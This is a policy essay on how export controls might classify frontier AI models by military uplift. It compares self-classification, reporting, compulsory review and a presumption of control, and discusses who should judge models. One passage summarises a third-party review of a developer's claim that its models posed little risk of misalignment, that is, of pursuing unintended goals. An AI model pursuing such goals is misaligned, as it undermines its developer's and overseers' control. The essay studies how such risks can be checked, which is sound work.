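The record of export enforcement is discouraging, because many violations came to light only when companies reported themselves. AI could make detection easier if developers run models on their own servers and keep logs of customers' requests for investigators to read, or harder if they publish the weights, since nobody then has such logs. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, so export controls can work only at the right "chokepoints."

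The inequality for when a company should ask for a ruling shows how much detection matters. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new frontier model is controlled ($p$) and a 30% chance that officials would discover a wrong classification ($q$). An adverse ruling would cost it $100 million ($L$), and waiting for the answer would cost $50 million ($D$). These figures are invented. Asking pays only if

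$$0.2 \times (0.3F - \$100\text{m}) > \$50\text{m}, \quad \text{or} \quad F > \frac{\$350\text{m}}{0.3} \approx \$1.17\text{bn}.$$

Here $F$ is everything the developer would lose if officials caught the error. Changing the other figures changes how large $F$ must be:

| Situation | Asking pays if $F$ exceeds |
|---|---|
| Figures above | $1.17 billion |
| Developer sees only a 5% chance of control | $3.67 billion |
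| Delay costs $10 million | $500 million |
| Chance of detection is 90% | $389 million |
| Delay costs $10 million and chance of detection is 90% | $167 million |

Fines alone are unlikely to reach $1.17 billion. RTX's $200 million settlement was about a sixth of that. At the standard maximum fine for an EAR violation, officials would need to prove more than 3,100 violations to reach $1.17 billion. That is conceivable if each foreign customer counts as a separate violation, but the government usually settles for far less than the maximum. A developer has more reason to fear an order that takes its best product offline than a fine.

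With figures like these, a purely voluntary procedure would mostly attract developers that already expect their model to be controlled or have some other reason to cooperate. Developers that are wrongly confident their model is not controlled would stay away, even though their judgment most needs checking.

The government could respond by raising the chance of detection instead of the fine. It could require developers to keep test records, protect employees who report concealed results, or make companies report incidents. Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, describes an incident-reporting bill, Representative Nate Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, which would cover models based on their capabilities. Officials could also reduce $D$ by testing a model while the developer runs its own final tests.

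### Can the review be quick and impartial?

AISI's four days of testing show that a government body can work at a developer's pace, but AISI could do so only because the test network already existed. Two models have now solved that network every time, so AISI will need a harder one to tell stronger models apart. For most military tasks, no government is known to have a comparable test ready. To keep a promise of an answer within 30 days, officials would have to spend months beforehand building tests for models that didn't exist yet.

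Impartiality is harder to secure, because the US government buys AI models for its armed forces and would also judge them. A defense ministry that wants a model may exaggerate the model's military uplift to keep foreign buyers from getting it, or may judge a favored supplier leniently because that supplier needs foreign sales. It could also use an adverse ruling as leverage in a contract dispute. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic a few months before the export order shows why outsiders would worry about this even if nobody acted improperly.

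Developers have a conflict of interest too. A company could tell the Pentagon that its model will transform military planning and then tell export officials that the model adds little. FLIR did something similar with its heat-sensing chip. Reviewers could deal with this with little effort by requiring the developer to submit its military sales presentations along with its test results.

The government's conflict of interest needs a structural remedy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes Executive Order 14409 for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards used to evaluate models, while federal agencies keep the final decision. These centers don't depend on developers for money, and they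 already have secure facilities and technical staff. But they do depend on government money, and the ones the paper names have contracts with the Defense Department, so they would not be independent of the government as a buyer of models.

A review can be fair even if the reviewer has interests, if someone else can check it. Officials could give written reasons, in a classified version if necessary, and an office that doesn't buy AI models could hear appeals. The export system has some of these checks, since the State, Defense and Commerce Departments can disagree with each other. Such checks slow the process, and companies have had to wait while the departments settled their disputes.

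### Leaving it to one side

Some people would rather have a single judge. The best case for leaving the judgment to developers alone is that they have done fairly well without being forced. OpenAI gave its own model the most alarming rating, and AISI's tests confirmed it. The companies that found weaknesses in widely used cryptography told the government promptly. Developers can also fix a problem within hours, whereas the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took both models away from everyone over a disputed jailbreak. Letting officials hold unreleased models and test results would give spies another place to steal them from.

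But those companies chose to speak, and their cases provide no information about companies that stayed silent. A high cyber rating may also help sales to customers who want a powerful model. Even an honest developer would still lack the state's half of the comparison.

One argument for having the state alone judge models is that national security is fundamentally a government function. Just Security makes this point and objects that current policy effectively delegates that function to private companies, some of which will be too cautious and others too permissive. Officials can also track the combined military uplift from a series of modest models, which no single developer can do.

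An agency that judged models alone would still need the developer's help. AISI could test GPT-6.2 Astra before release because OpenAI gave it a version with the cyber safeguards switched off. The agency would need the same access, plus the developer's knowledge of which prompts and tools bring out the model's best performance. A developer that had no part in the decision would have less reason to volunteer that knowledge. In practice, the agency and the developer would therefore share the judgment, but the developer would not have written a conclusion that it could be held to.

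### Outside evaluators as a third judge

Independent evaluators could check both sides. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit, assess the risk that AI agents used inside the companies would go rogue. METR says the report notes any redactions by the companies that were important to its conclusions.

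Such a judge can find weaknesses in a company's argument even when its conclusion is probably right, as a later review shows. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue goals their developer didn't intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." An official who checked only Anthropic's conclusion would have approved it without learning that the reasoning might fail for the next, more capable model.

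The review covered misalignment, not weapons, and the reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

Since then, Anthropic has given evaluators more access. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff members received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risk. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions, but readers couldn't check much of the evidence behind them.

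*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has granted. The last point seems the most serious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. Congress or an agency could fix that by giving evaluators a legal right of access.

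Evaluators also need a specific claim to evaluate. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. She is discussing loss of control over AI, but the same is true of military uplift. When an exporter classifies a gateway under 5A002, an outsider can test that claim, which isn't possible when a developer describes its model's uplift as "limited".

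### When export law keeps the evaluators out

Export law could itself prevent a good review. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) explain in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that many of the best people to test a model for biological weapons risks are foreigners. If a test produces controlled information about a toxin, showing the result to a British colleague in California can be a deemed export that requires a license. Getting one can take a month or more, while developers try to finish their evaluations in weeks. They can delay the release, use only US testers, or share the results without a license and risk a penalty.

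Under the EAR, developers can share certain biological technology without a license with people from the 43 countries of the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological weapons. The ITAR have exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia, but these don't cover controlled information about biological agents. Both agencies can issue authorizations that last several years. These help with a permanent team, but not with an expert a developer needs next week.

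Even American testers face some uncertainty. The EAR prohibit US persons from doing anything they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons anywhere in the world. Bloomfield and his co-authors think honest safety testing shouldn't count, but they want BIS to confirm it. In October 2025, OpenAI complained to the White House that export controls were an obstacle to safety testing, and asked for a general authorization covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

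Tests for conventional military uplift could run into the ITAR even more often, because a good test would try to elicit the kind of technical data that the Munitions List covers. The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 raised a related problem because it applied to all foreign persons. On its face, it would have kept a foreign government's testers from using either model unless Commerce licensed or exempted them, which could have prevented the kind of outside check that AISI later did for OpenAI.

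Bloomfield and colleagues propose clear guidance and a narrow exception for approved organizations. The exception could be limited to testers from low-risk countries and require staff screening, regular audits and records that officials can inspect. This would create some risk of leaks, but developers could use competent testers without breaking the law. Bloomfield and colleagues would still keep some legal pressure on developers, because a developer that may be liable for controlled information in its model's answers has a good reason to find out what those answers contain.

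### One model under four designs

Suppose the government publishes a limit of 65% on a test of military planning. A developer tests its new model carefully but with ordinary prompts, gets 50%, and honestly concludes that the model is not subject to control. A foreign general staff could get 66% from the same model with better prompts. Whether anyone notices in time depends on how the government has designed the classification procedure.

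Under free self-classification, the developer classifies its own model and releases it without notifying anyone. This costs almost nothing, but a wrong classification comes to light only if an employee, a competitor or an intelligence agency happens to discover it.

If the developer also has to report its classification, officials know that the model exists. A report like the annual one for encryption products would contain the conclusion but not the 50%, and might arrive a year late. A better report would include the test results and prompts and reach officials on the day of release. A specialist might then see that the prompts were poor, but the army could already be using the model.

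If developers must file a request before release and officials have a deadline to answer it, the specialist's work happens before the model is out. The developer gives officials the model and its results, and may release the model after 30 days unless they object. In this case, the officials try better prompts, get 66% and block the release. They could still miss the problem or run out of time. The duty to file must also depend on something simple, such as training compute, because this developer would never have filed if it had to do so only when it thought its model was controlled.

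Under a presumption of control, the developer must prove that the model is below the limit. BIS uses this approach for advanced chips, where a foundry can often prove it by calculating a transistor count. An AI developer would have to prove that nobody will find prompts good enough to reach 65%. Large companies could pay for months of tests, but a small one with a harmless model might give up on foreign customers.

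The table compares the designs for 100 such models, 20 of which exceed the limit when someone prompts them well. It assumes that all 100 developers honestly classify their models as uncontrolled, 20 of them wrongly, that a 30-day wait costs $50 million, and that proving a model harmless takes 90 days. All the figures are invented, including the detection rates.

| Design | Controlled models caught before release | Caught after release | Never caught | Total cost of delay |
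|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free self-classification | 0 | 6 | 14 | None |
| Self-classification with reports | 0 | 10 | 10 | None |
| Compulsory request with deadline | 18 | 1 | 1 | $5 billion |
| Presumption of control | 19 | 0 | 1 | $15 billion |

On these numbers, the compulsory request costs about $280 million in delay for each controlled model that officials stop, and developers of harmless models bear most of that cost. The presumption costs another $10 billion to stop one more controlled model. Someone who expected a single misjudged model to cause enormous harm might still choose the presumption, but they would have to believe that the extra months of testing find what a 30-day review misses.

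The column for models caught after release means different things for hosted models and for models with published weights. A developer can switch off a hosted model, so a late discovery still limits the damage. Once the developer has published the weights, catching the error achieves almost nothing, and reports are hardly better than free self-classification. This is a good reason to use detailed reports for most hosted models, and a compulsory request before a developer releases the weights of a very capable model.

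### What it should take to block a release

Once a reviewer objects, someone has to decide whether the release stops and who has to prove what. In June 2026, the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's models by letter, without a hearing. Anthropic later circulated a draft bill in Congress that would make blocking a model much harder. The Next Web reported in October that, under the draft, the government would first have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

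*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, objected that the draft seemed to create an "enormously high bar" for stopping any AI company and that it would override significant parts of state law. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

The requirement would force officials to show their evidence to a judge, making it harder to punish a company for political reasons or over one disputed jailbreak. But it fits military uplift badly. A model that let a hostile army repair its tanks twice as fast would be a serious problem but probably not an imminent catastrophe, so the government would lose its case. A standard based on uplift could instead require officials to show that the model gives a named type of military a substantial advantage over what it already has. Officials could impose a short hold at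 once and present classified evidence to a judge in private within a few weeks.

Courts may demand something like this anyway if model weights count as speech under the First Amendment. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights mainly work as instructions for machines, unlike source code, which programmers also use to express ideas to each other. The contrary view, published in Lawfare, is that language models are models of expression and have a clear claim to the strongest protection. Karn raised a similar question about his diskette in the 1990s, but the appeals court did not decide it.

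Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends that any system for licensing weights include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. For licensing schemes that restrict speech, these protections generally include clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court and a requirement that the government justify a refusal. A compulsory request with a published limit and a firm deadline could meet these conditions. A presumption of control would have trouble meeting them because it makes the developer justify the release. The current review of frontier models would also have trouble if it became mandatory, because its threshold is secret.

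A rule requiring advance review is most legally vulnerable when it covers open-weight models, which are also the ones officials most need to review in advance. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate these models. A broad rule that delayed every open release would be easy to challenge in court. A rule would be more likely to survive if it were limited to a few dangerous abilities and backed by evidence.

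The Law Reform Institute, where Khawam is managing director, recommends a similar narrowing for other reasons. Under the risk-based approach it set out in Just Security, officials would set stricter expectations for the most sensitive technologies and more flexible expectations for ordinary dual-use fields. Developers would get incentives to build strong internal controls and to help the government identify the most serious risks. BIS and DDTC would draw on the defense and intelligence agencies for strategic assessments and on the National Institute of Standards and Technology for technical expertise.

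Applying this to the four designs would mean a compulsory request for a model that can help design missiles or break into hardened networks, and a report for one that plans deliveries. Officials would have to decide in advance which abilities belong in the strict group, and remove an ability once free foreign models offered the same help, even if the agency that added it still wanted it controlled.
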